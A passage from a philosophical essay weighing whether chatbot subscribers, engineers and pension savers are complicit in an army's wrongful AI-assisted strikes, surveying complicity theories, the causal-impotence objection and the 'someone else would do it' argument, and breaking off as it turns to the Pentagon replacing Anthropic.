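McPherson's definition also has gaps, some of which he points out. The hunter's plan requires that nobody stop him, but not everyone who fails to stop him is complicit, so the definition needs a limit on which roles count. It must also cover chains in which the shopper is complicit with the retailer and the retailer with the wholesaler. This matters for AI because a company such as Palantir may stand between the model's maker and the army. Katz objects that a company with millions of customers already has all the customers it needs, so it is hard to see how one more fills a role unless the purchase contributes something.

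Martin (2014), in *Consumer Complicity in Factory Farming*, argues that companies decide what to make by predicting demand, and that one buyer matters to them only as a member of a group that signals demand for a type of product. A shopper who buys factory-farmed chicken joins that group if she knows, or culpably fails to know, the combined effect of the group's purchases. Martin thinks she then shares in the wrong even if her own purchase made no difference to it.

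This account also limits complicity to people who join the group that signals demand for a product. A vegetarian who splits the bill with meat-eating friends helps pay for the meat but does not join the group that signals demand for it. Someone who orders the vegetarian dish at a restaurant that also serves meat does not join that group either, even though such dishes often earn the restaurant more than meat dishes do. By the same reasoning, someone who subscribes to a chatbot signals demand for chatbots, not for targeting tools.

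Katz doubts that buyers form a group whose members are responsible for what the others do. Someone shopping for a dress is not thinking about other shoppers or trying to act together with them. A reader of Martin's essay raised a different problem, the case of someone who orders the vegetarian dish because they hope the profit will help the chain sell more meat. Martin agrees that this seems worse than ordering it out of hunger, but is not convinced that the motive makes the diner complicit. A subscriber who pays because they want the company to win more bombing contracts would be in the same position. It seems strange to say that this person is no more complicit than someone who just wants help with emails, and Kutz's account handles the case better because it considers what people intend.

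### Agents and professions

Bazargan-Forward thinks that many cases of complicity need no special theory. Suppose I want an enemy dead. I could ask a friend who is 60% likely to do it, or build a machine that is 60% likely to work. If the enemy dies, I am responsible in both cases because I culpably caused the death. Gardner would resist this, because he thinks that getting someone else to kill is a different kind of wrong from killing, but he agrees that the person who asks is responsible.

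Bazargan-Forward argues that people can be complicit in an act they did not cause if it was done by their agent, meaning someone who has agreed to act on their behalf. In one example, a disabled man asks an acquaintance to clean his front yard. She happens to drive past, dislikes the look of the yard and cleans it without realising whose it is, carelessly ruining the neighbour's orchids. His request did not lead her to do it, yet Bazargan-Forward holds that he owes the neighbour something, because he had made her his agent for that job. The criminals who paid for the hitman likewise made the villain their agent when they accepted his promise to use the money for a murder, so even the donor whose money was never used is complicit.

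This relation comes in degrees. It is stronger when both sides see it as acting on someone's behalf, when more is at stake and when the agreement is firmer. A weak relation also makes a person responsible for less of what the other does. If the woman had recklessly killed the neighbour's child, the man would bear little or no responsibility for it.

Some accomplices have no such relation. Bazargan-Forward describes a woman with a grudge against a bank who sees robbers inside and keeps a police car away by pretending to need help. The robbers never learn of her. Bazargan-Forward replies that she is responsible because she helped cause the robbery to succeed, so the account has two ways in which a person can be responsible.

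Of the four people, only the pension saver has an agent, the fund that invests on their behalf. The fund's job is to provide a pension, however, so the saver would bear very little responsibility for a bombing. The subscriber has bought a service and has not asked the company to act for them. An engineer acts on behalf of the company, which may make the company responsible for the engineer's actions, but not the reverse. If the targeting engineer is responsible for the bombing, it is because they helped cause it.

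Pauer-Studer's own account concerns professional roles. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the courts that the Nazi SS set up to try its own members. Morgen took considerable risks to prosecute SS officers. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders and persuaded an SS court to issue a warrant against Adolf Eichmann for stealing diamonds. Kutz's principle does not easily apply to Morgen, because he had no intention of taking part in the mass murder of Jews and was shocked when he discovered it.

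Morgen, an SS judge, thought of himself as an ordinary judge serving justice. Pauer-Studer argues that this was incoherent, because a judge's work has to aim at justice and the SS courts, which answered to Himmler, made that impossible. In general, she regards professionals as complicit if their institution has made untenable the description of their job that would clear them. She rejects the simpler rule that anyone who works for an organisation is complicit in what it does, because some people stay to subvert the organisation.

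No AI company resembles the SS, but the test applies to other professions too. The targeting engineer might say, "I help officers tell soldiers from civilians." That is a respectable job only if the officers check the tool's output, and in the example they don't. The grid engineer could say, "I keep the lights on," which is true whatever the army does.

The test may excuse too many people. A cook at an SS barracks could cook well, because nothing about the SS prevented good cooking. If the cook's description of the job holds up, Pauer-Studer seems to have no grounds for objecting, although the cook fed the people who ran the camps. The test also doesn't cover customers or savers, who have no professional role.

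### Benefiting, condoning and association

Most of these philosophers separate complicity from other ways of being involved in a wrong, of which benefiting is the easiest to confuse with complicity. McPherson imagines a reckless driver who hits a deer and leaves it by the road. Someone who takes the deer home and eats it benefits from the killing, but has not helped the driver or filled a role in any plan. For a similar reason, Gardner does not count companies that profit from roads built by slaves as complicit in the slavery. They may be doing wrong, but they did not help cause the slavery. If the chatbot improved because of what Google learned from the army, the subscriber would benefit from the contract, but that alone would not make them complicit.

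*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary by Joseph Reagle, names other relations to a wrong that need not involve contributing to it. They include conniving at the wrong (knowingly letting it pass), condoning it, consorting with the wrongdoer and being close by. A person who posts online that the bombed families deserved it has condoned the bombing. The post is wrong, but it did not contribute to the bombing, which was already over. Someone who plays football with the targeting engineer is merely associated with the bombing.

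The four relations also appear in the summary's list of complicit contributors, because any of them can become a way of helping. If officers read the post and it encourages them to bomb more homes, its author has contributed to the later attacks. Silence can also contribute. McPherson suggests that a game warden who ignores the hunter does something objectionable, and that a friend who could have stopped the hunt with a word perhaps does too, though he is unsure whether to call it complicity. Gardner is more willing to call a failure to prevent a wrong complicity, especially when the person was well placed to step in. A safety reviewer at the company who noticed the army's failures and said nothing would be a much stronger candidate for complicity than a subscriber who did the same.

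### The four people compared

None of these philosophers wrote about the four people, so the verdicts in the table apply their conditions by extension.

| Account | Subscriber | Grid engineer | Targeting engineer | Pension saver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lepora and Goodin: knowing contribution | Yes, very slightly | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Gardner: help that succeeds | Only if the fee actually helped | Probably not | Yes, if the army used their work | Probably not |
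| Kutz: intentional participation | No | Yes, weakly | Yes | Probably not |
| McPherson: cooperating with a wrongful plan | No | Probably not | Yes | Possibly |
| Martin: joining a consumer group | No | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bazargan-Forward: causing harm or having an agent | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, as a cause | Very weakly, if at all |
| Pauer-Studer: professional role | Not covered | No | Yes | Not covered |

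The accounts agree most about the targeting engineer, whom every account that covers employees counts as complicit. Most people would say the same without any theory. That judgment could still change with the details. If the army had switched off the ranking feature before the bombing, Gardner would see only a failed contribution, while Kutz would say the engineer had done their part.

The verdict on subscribers varies almost as little from one account to another. No account implies that they are more than slightly complicit, and only a very broad definition of contributing makes them complicit at all. Anyone who thinks subscribers are seriously to blame therefore needs a further argument, for instance that even a small contribution to a terrible wrong matters a great deal.

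The grid engineer is a harder case. Katz reads Kutz as holding that all employees bear some responsibility for the foreseeable wrongs of their company, because they pursue its goals together. That is plausible for a firm with one main business, but less so for a conglomerate, where the grid software and the targeting tool might have little in common except the company that makes them. On the causal accounts, the engineer's complicity depends partly on whether the grid software is profitable. If it is, it helps to fund everything else the company does, but if it loses money, the company may have less to spend on the army's tool. The engineer's position would change if their work also improved Gemini, since they would then be helping to build what the army uses.

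No account clearly settles whether the pension saver is complicit. McPherson's principle makes the saver more complicit than the subscriber, because a customer can buy the harmless product alone, while a shareholder's return includes profit from the targeting tool. But the saver may not be cooperating with the company at all, since the fund bought its shares from a previous owner. For the same reason, a causal account usually makes the subscriber more complicit, because the subscriber's money does reach the company. On Kutz's account, the answer depends on whether owning a share counts as taking part in what the company does. Some philosophers say that it does, but that lending the company money does not.

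## The objection that one person makes no difference

A subscriber may accept that an army is doing wrong and that the AI company is complicit, and still see no point in cancelling. The company has millions of other customers, and the army won't notice that one of them has gone. Philosophers call this the causal-impotence objection, or the inefficacy objection. It has two premises:

1. One person's purchase, job or share changes nothing.
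2. If withholding something changes nothing, there is no moral reason to withhold it.

If one person's choice makes no difference, and a choice is wrong only if it makes a difference, then customers, employees and investors may carry on as they are. The objection also casts doubt on whether they are complicit at all. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that if we shouldn't expect one purchase to change how much a wrongdoing firm produces, we shouldn't expect it to change the firm's revenue either, so the buyer does nothing to support the firm. This argument doesn't hold for chatbot subscriptions, because subscribers pay the company directly and its income falls by $20 a month when one leaves. But the loss probably makes no difference to what the company does for the army.

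Most of the debate is about factory-farmed chicken. People who buy chicken are in much the same position as chatbot subscribers, because both groups are very large and nobody at the other end of the supply chain knows that any particular buyer exists.

### Small chances of large effects

The usual reply to the claim that one purchase changes nothing is that it probably changes nothing but might change a great deal. On this view, the purchase should be judged by its expected effect, which is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving a hundred lives has the same expected effect as saving one life for certain.

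Budolfson quotes the best-known version of the argument, by the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Suppose 250 million Americans each eat 25 chickens a year. The industry won't react if one of them stops, but it must react at some point, and Norcross guesses that it takes 10,000 people. Each time another 10,000 people give up chicken, the industry raises 250,000 fewer birds a year. Anyone who gives it up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing such a group, so the expected effect is 250,000 divided by 10,000, or 25 birds a year, which is exactly what that person used to eat. Norcross doesn't know how many people it really takes, but the expected effect would be the same if it took more, because each person's chance would be smaller and the cut in production larger in the same proportion.

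Peter Singer argued the same way in 1980, and Kagan (2011) put the argument in general terms. If every Tth purchase makes a butcher order another T chickens, each purchase has a 1 in T chance of making T more chickens suffer, so the expected effect of a purchase is that one more chicken suffers, whatever T is.

Budolfson describes a case in which this arithmetic fails. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour who burns them. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month, 5,000 more than usual. Buying one shirt would have an expected effect of one extra shirt only if the buyer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of making the 18,001st purchase. But Richard has never come close to selling that many, and a buyer who knows this should put the chance at practically zero.

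Budolfson thinks real supply chains work like this. Supermarkets let some meat go out of date, and wholesalers sell their surplus to dog food plants. This slack absorbs small changes in demand before they reach a farm. It needn't be large as long as it is reliable, just as one more vote is almost certain to be irrelevant when a candidate has a small but dependable lead. He also applies Norcross's argument to electricity, where he finds it absurd that switching off the lights at home would cut power stations' output by a proportionate amount. This seems to me his weakest example, because a grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so a power station somewhere probably does burn slightly less fuel.

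In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman reply that a shopper can't tell from the existence of buffers how near the threshold is. If an egg producer restocks a warehouse only when it is nearly empty, the buffer is a large threshold, and somebody's purchase will trigger the next delivery. If a supermarket always throws away the same amount of meat, that waste can't absorb a change in what people buy. Richard's customer knows his monthly sales and a voter in a safe state has seen the polls, but hardly any shopper knows anything comparable about chicken.

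McMullen and Halteman also estimate that one purchase has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. A typical large grower raises 329,000 chickens a year, or about 900 a day, and the smallest change a distributor can make is probably to delay a shipment by a day. The estimate assumes that a shopper is equally likely to be at any distance from the threshold, which Budolfson disputes. McMullen and Halteman's other argument doesn't need that assumption. A chicken that nobody buys today is still in the shop tomorrow and brings the next reduced order a little closer, whereas votes stop mattering once an election is over.

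Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) give a better answer to Budolfson in *Counting Your Chickens*. They accept what he says about Richard but deny that the poultry industry is like that. They cite an economic estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The figure is below a million because higher demand raises the price, which puts some buyers off. The effect of a million purchases is the sum of their individual effects, so each purchase adds 0.76 chickens on average. Your own purchase can have an expected effect near zero only if other people's purchases have much larger ones, and there is no obvious reason why yours should have a smaller effect. Spread over a week and the whole country, a million extra chickens comes to fewer than three per supermarket, and an average supermarket sells more than a thousand.

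Their other argument is about how little shoppers know. A well-informed person can predict that Americans will eat between 9 and 10 billion chickens in a year, but not whether the total will be 9.601 or 9.602 billion. Production may well stay flat for long stretches and then jump. Since shoppers don't know how close the next jump is, a sensible estimate of one purchase's effect averages over both. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that even someone who could predict the total to within about 20 million birds should expect one purchase to add at least 0.68 chickens. This reasoning fails for Richard's customer only if the customer knows Richard's sales very precisely compared with their distance from the threshold.

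They also reply to the idea that a small signal gets lost on its way up a long supply chain. If shops sent their orders by carrier pigeon and only one pigeon in ten arrived, the expected effect of one purchase would fall to a tenth, but so would the effect of a million purchases. Since a million purchases clearly do affect production, the signals must be reaching producers.

Isaacs and colleagues agree that most single purchases change nothing. But they argue that people tend to treat a very small chance of making a difference as no chance, which is a mistake when the possible effect is large enough. I think they are right about buying chicken, but it is less clear whether their argument works for AI.

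### A boycott with a known target

Suppose an AI company announces that it will drop its military contract if 5 million customers cancel by the end of the year, and that ending the contract would prevent 1,000 wrongful deaths. This assumes, among other things, that no rival would take over the contract. One customer's cancellation ends the contract only if exactly 4,999,999 others cancel. How likely that is depends on what the customer knows about the other customers.

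Suppose a company will change course only if 5 million customers cancel. If any number of other cancellations from 0 to 10 million is equally likely, one customer's chance of tipping the balance is about 1 in 10 million. But earlier boycotts might suggest that about 1 million people will cancel, with a standard deviation of 200,000, so the total will very probably fall between 600,000 and 1.4 million. Five million is then 20 standard deviations above the expected total. If the total follows a bell curve, the chance of tipping the balance is less than 1 in 10^90.

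| What the customer believes | Chance of tipping the balance | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of others from 0 to 10 million is equally likely to cancel | About 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |
| About 1 million others will cancel, give or take 200,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| The same, but with a 1% chance that the forecast is worthless and any number from 0 to 10 million is equally likely | About 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |
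| About 1 million others will cancel, but the company's threshold is secret and could equally well be anywhere from 500,000 to 10 million | About 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |

An expected effect of 0.0001 deaths amounts to a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a life. Many people would put up with a slightly worse chatbot for that. A one in a million chance is much less persuasive, but anyone who calls it "practically zero" is still placing more confidence in a forecast than they should.

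The last row is the most realistic, because a company that responds to cancellations will hardly ever publish the number that would change its decision, and its directors may not know it. Not knowing the threshold helps the boycotter's case as much as not knowing what other people will do. But the customer must still think it fairly likely that enough people could cancel to reach the threshold. Someone who believes that no plausible number of cancellations would change the company's decision should cut all these chances drastically.

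A boycott is a poor plan for the group as well as for each member when the threshold for success is known and far out of reach. Suppose a company would end a military contract only if far more than 2 million customers cancelled. If 1 million are going to cancel and campaigners could persuade at most another million, the contract will survive. The campaigners might do better to pick a company with a lower threshold or write to their representatives. One customer's powerlessness is morally puzzling only when there are enough willing people to change the outcome and each of them, reasoning correctly, decides not to join.

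The chicken argument also transfers imperfectly to AI because a single contract is all or nothing. In Norcross's example, a higher threshold triggers a bigger cut, so the size of the threshold doesn't change the expected effect of one purchase. But ending a contract saves no more lives if it takes 50 million cancellations instead of 5 million. An AI company is also more like Richard because it makes one decision about a contract, while the poultry industry makes thousands of separate decisions about orders, each with its own threshold.

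Buying a chatbot subscription isn't demand for air strikes in the way that buying chicken is demand for chicken. Isaacs and colleagues think their argument extends to other products that the world would be better off without, as long as large increases in consumption do serious harm. A critic of AI subscriptions therefore has to show that more chatbot customers would lead to more wrongful military use, which isn't obvious. Extra revenue could pay for models that an army uses, but a company that loses its civilian customers might rely more heavily on the army.

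McMullen and Halteman point out that paying a phone bill also supports factory farming a little, because phone company employees eat chicken. They estimate that $100 spent on a phone bill leads to about 1.6 extra cents of spending on meat and eggs. They conclude that everyone in a modern economy has some connection to factory farming, and that the size of the connection is what matters. A chatbot subscription lies somewhere between buying chicken and paying a phone bill. The link is closer than the phone bill's because the money goes to the company that builds the military tool, but the subscriber isn't ordering the tool.

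One employee is usually more likely to make a difference than one customer because there are fewer employees. Suppose 20 engineers can build a targeting tool, and the company will abandon it if ten refuse. If every number of refusals among the other 19 is equally likely, there is a 1 in 20 chance that exactly nine refuse, so that one more stops the project. That is half a million times the chance that the boycotting customer had, though the calculation leaves out whether the company would hire other engineers. So the claim that one person changes nothing is often true of a customer, or of a small investor selling a few shares, but it can be false of an engineer.

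### Acts that change nothing

There may be a moral reason to cancel a subscription even if cancelling would change nothing. Budolfson, who makes this objection about purchases, accepts that joining in a group assault is wrong even if the victim would have suffered just as much without one of the attackers. Each attacker violates the victim's rights. But paying for a chatbot isn't much like hitting someone, so this example doesn't help decide what subscribers should do. A closer comparison would involve many people who each do something tiny.

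Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) introduced the standard examples. In one, 10,000 men lie in a desert in agonising thirst, and 10,000 people nearby each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man about a drop more, and no man can feel the difference. In the other, a thousand torturers each turn a dial up by one notch, increasing the electric current through a victim. The victim can't tell any setting from the next, but the thousandth setting is excruciating. If there were no moral reason to do or avoid an act whose effect no one can feel, everyone could keep their water and every torturer would be innocent, which hardly anyone can accept.

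It is much harder to say why the objection is wrong. Parfit's first answer was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what puts an act in the set. One of 1,000 torturers, who turned the dial up one notch without adding to the pain, can say that the other 999 did the harm. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit wrote that "the mistake was mine" and gave up appealing to what people do together.

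Kagan would say that the torturers' case must contain thresholds too. If the victim feels nothing at the start and agony at the end, some notch must make the pain worse, and each torturer risks turning the dial by that notch. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, reports that philosophers still disagree about whether every such case has sharp thresholds, and that Nefsky doubts it. Nefsky also thinks that even with thresholds, the small chance of slightly easing one man's thirst might count for less than the wish to keep one's own water. I find that hard to believe. Ten thousand pints relieve 10,000 men, so the average pint relieves one man's agony. Unless something makes your pint less effective than average, its expected effect is large.

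Some of what subscribers do for an AI company is like filling the water cart. Their fees help pay for the next model, but an officer using it couldn't detect what any one fee contributed. If the military then uses the model in an unlawful bombing campaign, the subscribers have together supplied part of what the campaign needed, although nobody can point to a difference that any one of them made.

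### Causing without changing

Katz argues that a person can contribute to an outcome without changing it, and compares two shoppers. Aisha stops at Bob's Dresses, a cart in a shopping mall, and Bob tells her that slaves make the dresses in a factory he owns. If she walks away, Bob may notice the lost sale and plan accordingly. Carla finds similar slave-made dresses at Big Box, a national chain. Suppose Big Box would stop stocking them only if sales fell below 10,000 a year, and it sells a million. Big Box will keep stocking the dresses whatever Carla does, so the outcome is overdetermined.

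Many people feel that both women would be complicit if they bought a slave-made dress. If buyers were complicit only when their purchase made a difference, Aisha could avoid complicity by buying the dress at Big Box instead of from Bob, which is absurd.

To explain how Carla contributes, Katz uses a test from legal theory called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a motion needs three votes and A, B, C and D all vote for it. The motion would have passed without A's vote, but that vote is still a cause because A, B and C were enough to pass it, and B and C alone were not. The same is true of each of the other votes. Katz also gives the example of 10,000 strangers who each throw a rock at a man. All the rocks hit him at once, though ten would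 have killed him. Without something like this test, it seems that nobody caused his death.

Suppose the boycotted company has 50 million subscribers and will keep the contract unless 5 million leave. Any 45,000,001 subscribers who stay are enough to keep it going, and everyone who stays belongs to many such groups. By this test, each of them is among the causes of the contract's survival, even if only 1 million people cancel and the outcome was never in doubt.

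Katz claims only that NESS fits what we think about such cases, not that it is the best theory of causation. He also uses causation to explain why Carla is in a worse moral position than someone who takes a discarded dress from the bin behind the shop. Both have a slave-made dress, but only Carla's money reaches Big Box.

However, being a cause in this sense may not matter much. Asker describes passengers on a sinking ship who bail out water with buckets, not realising that infallible pumps will start just in time to save it. If they bail fast enough, they cause the ship to stay afloat, but their work is pointless because the pumps would have saved it anyway. By the same reasoning, a subscriber who helps cause a contract to survive may have had little reason to avoid doing so if the contract would have survived anyway.

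### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks the missing idea is helping, which requires more than being a cause but less than making a difference. Her example is voters who want Clinton to beat Trump. Few of them expect her to win by a single vote. They vote because they think their ballot makes a little real progress towards electing her, and Nefsky thinks they are right.

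Asker sets out the conditions precisely. Applied to the boycott, cancelling could help to end the contract if two things are true when the person cancels:

- The contract might end, at least partly because enough people cancel.
- It might survive, at least partly because too few do.

One person's contribution can help only if the outcome is still open. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, changes Parfit's desert case so that a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart however many people pour in their water. Adding a pint then does nothing to help. Similarly, cancelling a subscription doesn't help to end a contract that the company can't leave for five years, but it may help in the months before a renewal that the directors are unsure about.

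Nefsky thinks this approach is needed because Kutz's participation account can't explain on its own why it is wrong to join in. If someone is told to add their pint because they would be doing their part in relieving the men's thirst, they can ask how adding a useless pint counts as doing their part. If the answer is that adding it expresses concern, they could express that just as well with a banner and keep the water. Similarly, a subscriber to an AI service could post a message of solidarity with the victims and keep paying.

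Nefsky supports this with the example of two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by puts in $5 and another $10, together enough for three bars. A third has only a quarter. Adding it would bring the total to $15.25, which still buys three bars. The third person would be taking part in a sense, but surely isn't morally required to add the quarter.

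Nefsky's account of helping has its own problems. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo replaces the other people in the desert with one mechanism that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding a pint seems pointless, since no one would notice it on top of 9,999 others and it would do nothing alone. Yet Nefsky's conditions for helping appear to hold, because the men might go on suffering for lack of water. Nefsky could answer that a mechanism doesn't act, and that helping depends on whether enough people act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 mechanisms, each as likely to release a pint as the person it replaced. It would be odd if a person had good reason to add water alongside 9,999 people but none alongside 9,999 machines that behave the same way.

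The first mechanism can also apply to the boycott. Suppose one corporate customer holds 6 million accounts, hardly anyone else is likely to cancel, and the outcome depends on whether that customer leaves. The contract might survive because too few accounts close, so a private subscriber's cancellation seems to help, but it would be as useless as the extra pint.

Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by Nefsky's own standards. Nefsky rejects expected-effect arguments partly because in some cases they yield a reason so weak that a minor convenience outweighs it, but according to Asker, helping doesn't provide a weighty enough reason in all the relevant cases either. I think the trouble is that an outcome can be more or less open. Whether a contract will end is open if the chance is 40% and also if it is 0.001%, but it would be strange to have equally strong reasons to cancel in both cases.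 If the strength of the reason depends on how likely cancellations are to matter, though, the appeal to helping starts to look a lot like an expected-effect argument.

Nefsky argues that people have an imperfect duty to help, which means that they must help enough of the time rather than at every opportunity. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong holds that it isn't wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on one particular sunny Sunday. Nefsky agrees, but adds that someone who never cuts down on driving has failed in their duty. On this view, the better question for a chatbot subscriber is usually whether they do a reasonable amount, over the years, about wrongs that they help to sustain, rather than whether renewing this month is wrong.

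### How much a slight contribution weighs

Katz thinks the causal-impotence objection doesn't rule out customers being complicit, but does show that their complicity is usually slight. He follows Lepora and Goodin, who measure how wrong an act of complicity is by multiplying the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution. Slavery is terrible, but Carla's contribution is so small that the product is small too. If tiny contributions to grave harms were always seriously wrong, much of ordinary life would be forbidden. Katz points out that lighting a gas oven creates a very small risk of killing somebody, yet doesn't seem wrong.

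Whether it is wrong for Carla to buy the slave-made dress therefore depends on the rest of her situation. If a fair-trade shop sells an equally nice dress at the same price, she has no good reason to choose the slave-made one, and buying it would be wrong. If the fair-trade dress costs three times as much and Carla is a mother on a low income buying something for her daughter's first day at school, buying the slave-made one may not be wrong. If she can easily afford the fair-trade dress but would rather spend more on other things, Katz leans towards saying that she should pay the higher price, though he isn't certain. He also thinks that buying the slave-made dress might be justified if she gives the money she saves to an effective charity.

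Katz suggests that people who refuse to be even slightly complicit often have reasons besides the size of their contribution. They want to live by their own values, or they worry that getting used to small wrongs will make them indifferent to larger ones. They may also owe something to the victims. Katz imagines Felix, who cares about a group that a politician has persecuted, but goes to a festival in her honour for the food and music. A friend from that group is hurt when he hears about it. Felix hasn't harmed anyone, and Katz would call what he did a kind of offence rather than a clear wrong, but the friend can fairly say that Felix could have shown more care by staying away.

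A subscriber could show the same sort of disregard for a family whose home was wrongly destroyed in an AI-assisted strike. The reason not to subscribe is weaker than the reason in Carla's case, because slaves make her dress, whereas making a chatbot doesn't require bombing anything. It could still be enough if a rival offers an equally good chatbot at the same price without the wrongful contract, but it would be outweighed if switching meant losing a tool the subscriber needs to earn a living. Katz concludes that such complicity is real but seldom settles what a person should do.

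## The argument that someone else would do it anyway

An engineer who builds a targeting tool, or an AI company that takes a military contract, can argue that the army would get the tool anyway, because the company could hire another engineer and the army could go to a rival. The strength of this excuse depends on their replaceability, meaning how far someone else would do the same thing if they refused. Unlike a subscriber, they can't argue that their part is too small to matter, since the tool may depend heavily on their work.

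Customers can hardly argue that someone else would do it anyway. When someone cancels a chatbot subscription, nobody takes their place, because the company already sells to everyone who wants one. By contrast, jobs and contracts are scarce, so someone else is usually waiting to take them, and an investor can sell a share only if someone else buys it.

### George and the keener rival

The standard example is George, a chemist in Bernard Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain of his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but points out that the research will continue without George, and that the job will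 otherwise go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

Under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, George should accept, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thinks many people would doubt that this could be the right answer. He objects that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connects this idea with integrity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work is about how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. If George must work on chemical weapons whenever the other applicant would do more harm, his opposition to them doesn't affect what he does with his life.

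Williams doesn't claim that integrity should always take priority. In his other case, a captain is about to have 20 villagers shot but will release 19 if Jim, a foreign visitor, shoots one. Williams allows that Jim perhaps should shoot, and objects only to calling this obvious.

### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist much like George and with British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid. Glover notes that if "someone else would do it anyway" is a good excuse in these cases, it excuses almost anything, including working as a hired killer, because someone else will always take the job. Most people don't take the excuse seriously in that case, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

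Glover separates this argument from the claim that one person's effect is too small to count. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have qualms, so each of them instead takes a single bean from each of 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers lose all their lunches again. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. This does not answer the weapons scientist, who argues that someone else would do the same work if he refused.

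Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Glover discusses an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that the question has to describe the act fully. The question then becomes what would happen if every qualified biologist took a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. As with one biologist, not much would change.

Glover's argument from side effects is more successful. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful research, which the rival for the job probably wouldn't have chosen. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, whereas a rival who failed to get the job would only complain about the job market. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when people lose confidence in a currency, fewer buy it, which lowers confidence further.

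Williams had already doubted that side effects would change the verdict on George, who isn't prominent enough to set an example. Glover admits that side effects may not be enough to justify refusing. If the scientist has no influence, a large family and no other prospects, the consequences may favour taking the job, and Glover seems willing to accept that. He rejects the principle, which he takes from the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me, because other people may suffer when someone keeps their own hands clean. He recalls the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* who only ever gave away one thing, an onion. An angel uses it to pull her out of a lake of fire, but when other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks.

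Glover is convincing about Jim, who could save 19 lives. George's case is less clear, because nobody knows how much more harm a keener chemist would do. Glover's disagreement with Williams matters only if that amount is large.

### What refusing changes

The effect of refusing is the harm that would happen if you took part, minus the harm that would happen if you didn't. The second amount includes any harm done by whoever takes your place.

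Suppose an engineer can build a targeting tool in six months, and the army will use it for the remaining 18 months of a two-year contract. The tool will cause ten wrongful deaths a month, or 180 in all. If the engineer refuses, the company needs two months to find an equally good replacement, so the army has the tool for only 16 months and 160 people die. Refusing therefore saves 20 lives rather than 180, which is still a large benefit from turning down a job.

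Now suppose this engineer would press for a warning that appears when a building shows signs of civilian use, and the replacement would not. The warning would cut wrongful deaths by 30%, so taking the job would lead to 126 deaths and refusing it to 160. But the managers may reject the warning, in which case taking the job would lead to 180 deaths. Taking the job therefore leads to fewer expected deaths than refusing it only if the chance that the managers accept the warning is above 37%.

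Suppliers also have to consider price and quality. For example, company A could supply an army with an AI system for a year. The army would use it to carry out 1,000 strikes a month, 2% of which would wrongly kill civilians. If A refused, the army would need three months to install a system from company B, and until then army staff would plan 200 strikes a month by hand, with the same error rate. B charges more, so the army could then afford only 800 strikes a month. B has also agreed to leave out some safety checks, so 3% of those strikes would wrongly kill civilians.

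| | Strikes | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A supplies the army for 12 months | 12,000 | 240 |
| A refuses: three months by hand | 600 | 12 |
| A refuses: nine months with B | 7,200 | 216 |
| A refuses: whole year | 7,800 | 228 |

Refusing prevents only 12 wrongful strikes, and if B's error rate were above about 3.2%, refusing would cause more of them. It also reduces the total number of strikes by 4,200, which could be disastrous for a country fighting off an invasion. But if the war is unjust, nearly all the strikes are wrong, and preventing 4,200 of them is the main benefit of refusing. So the result depends less on B's error rate than on whether the objector opposes mistaken strikes or the war itself.

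### How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic

The best real test of the argument is the Pentagon's break with Anthropic over the company's two limits on how its AI could be used. Anthropic looked hard to replace, because in February Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the military's classified networks. An official admitted that replacing it quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

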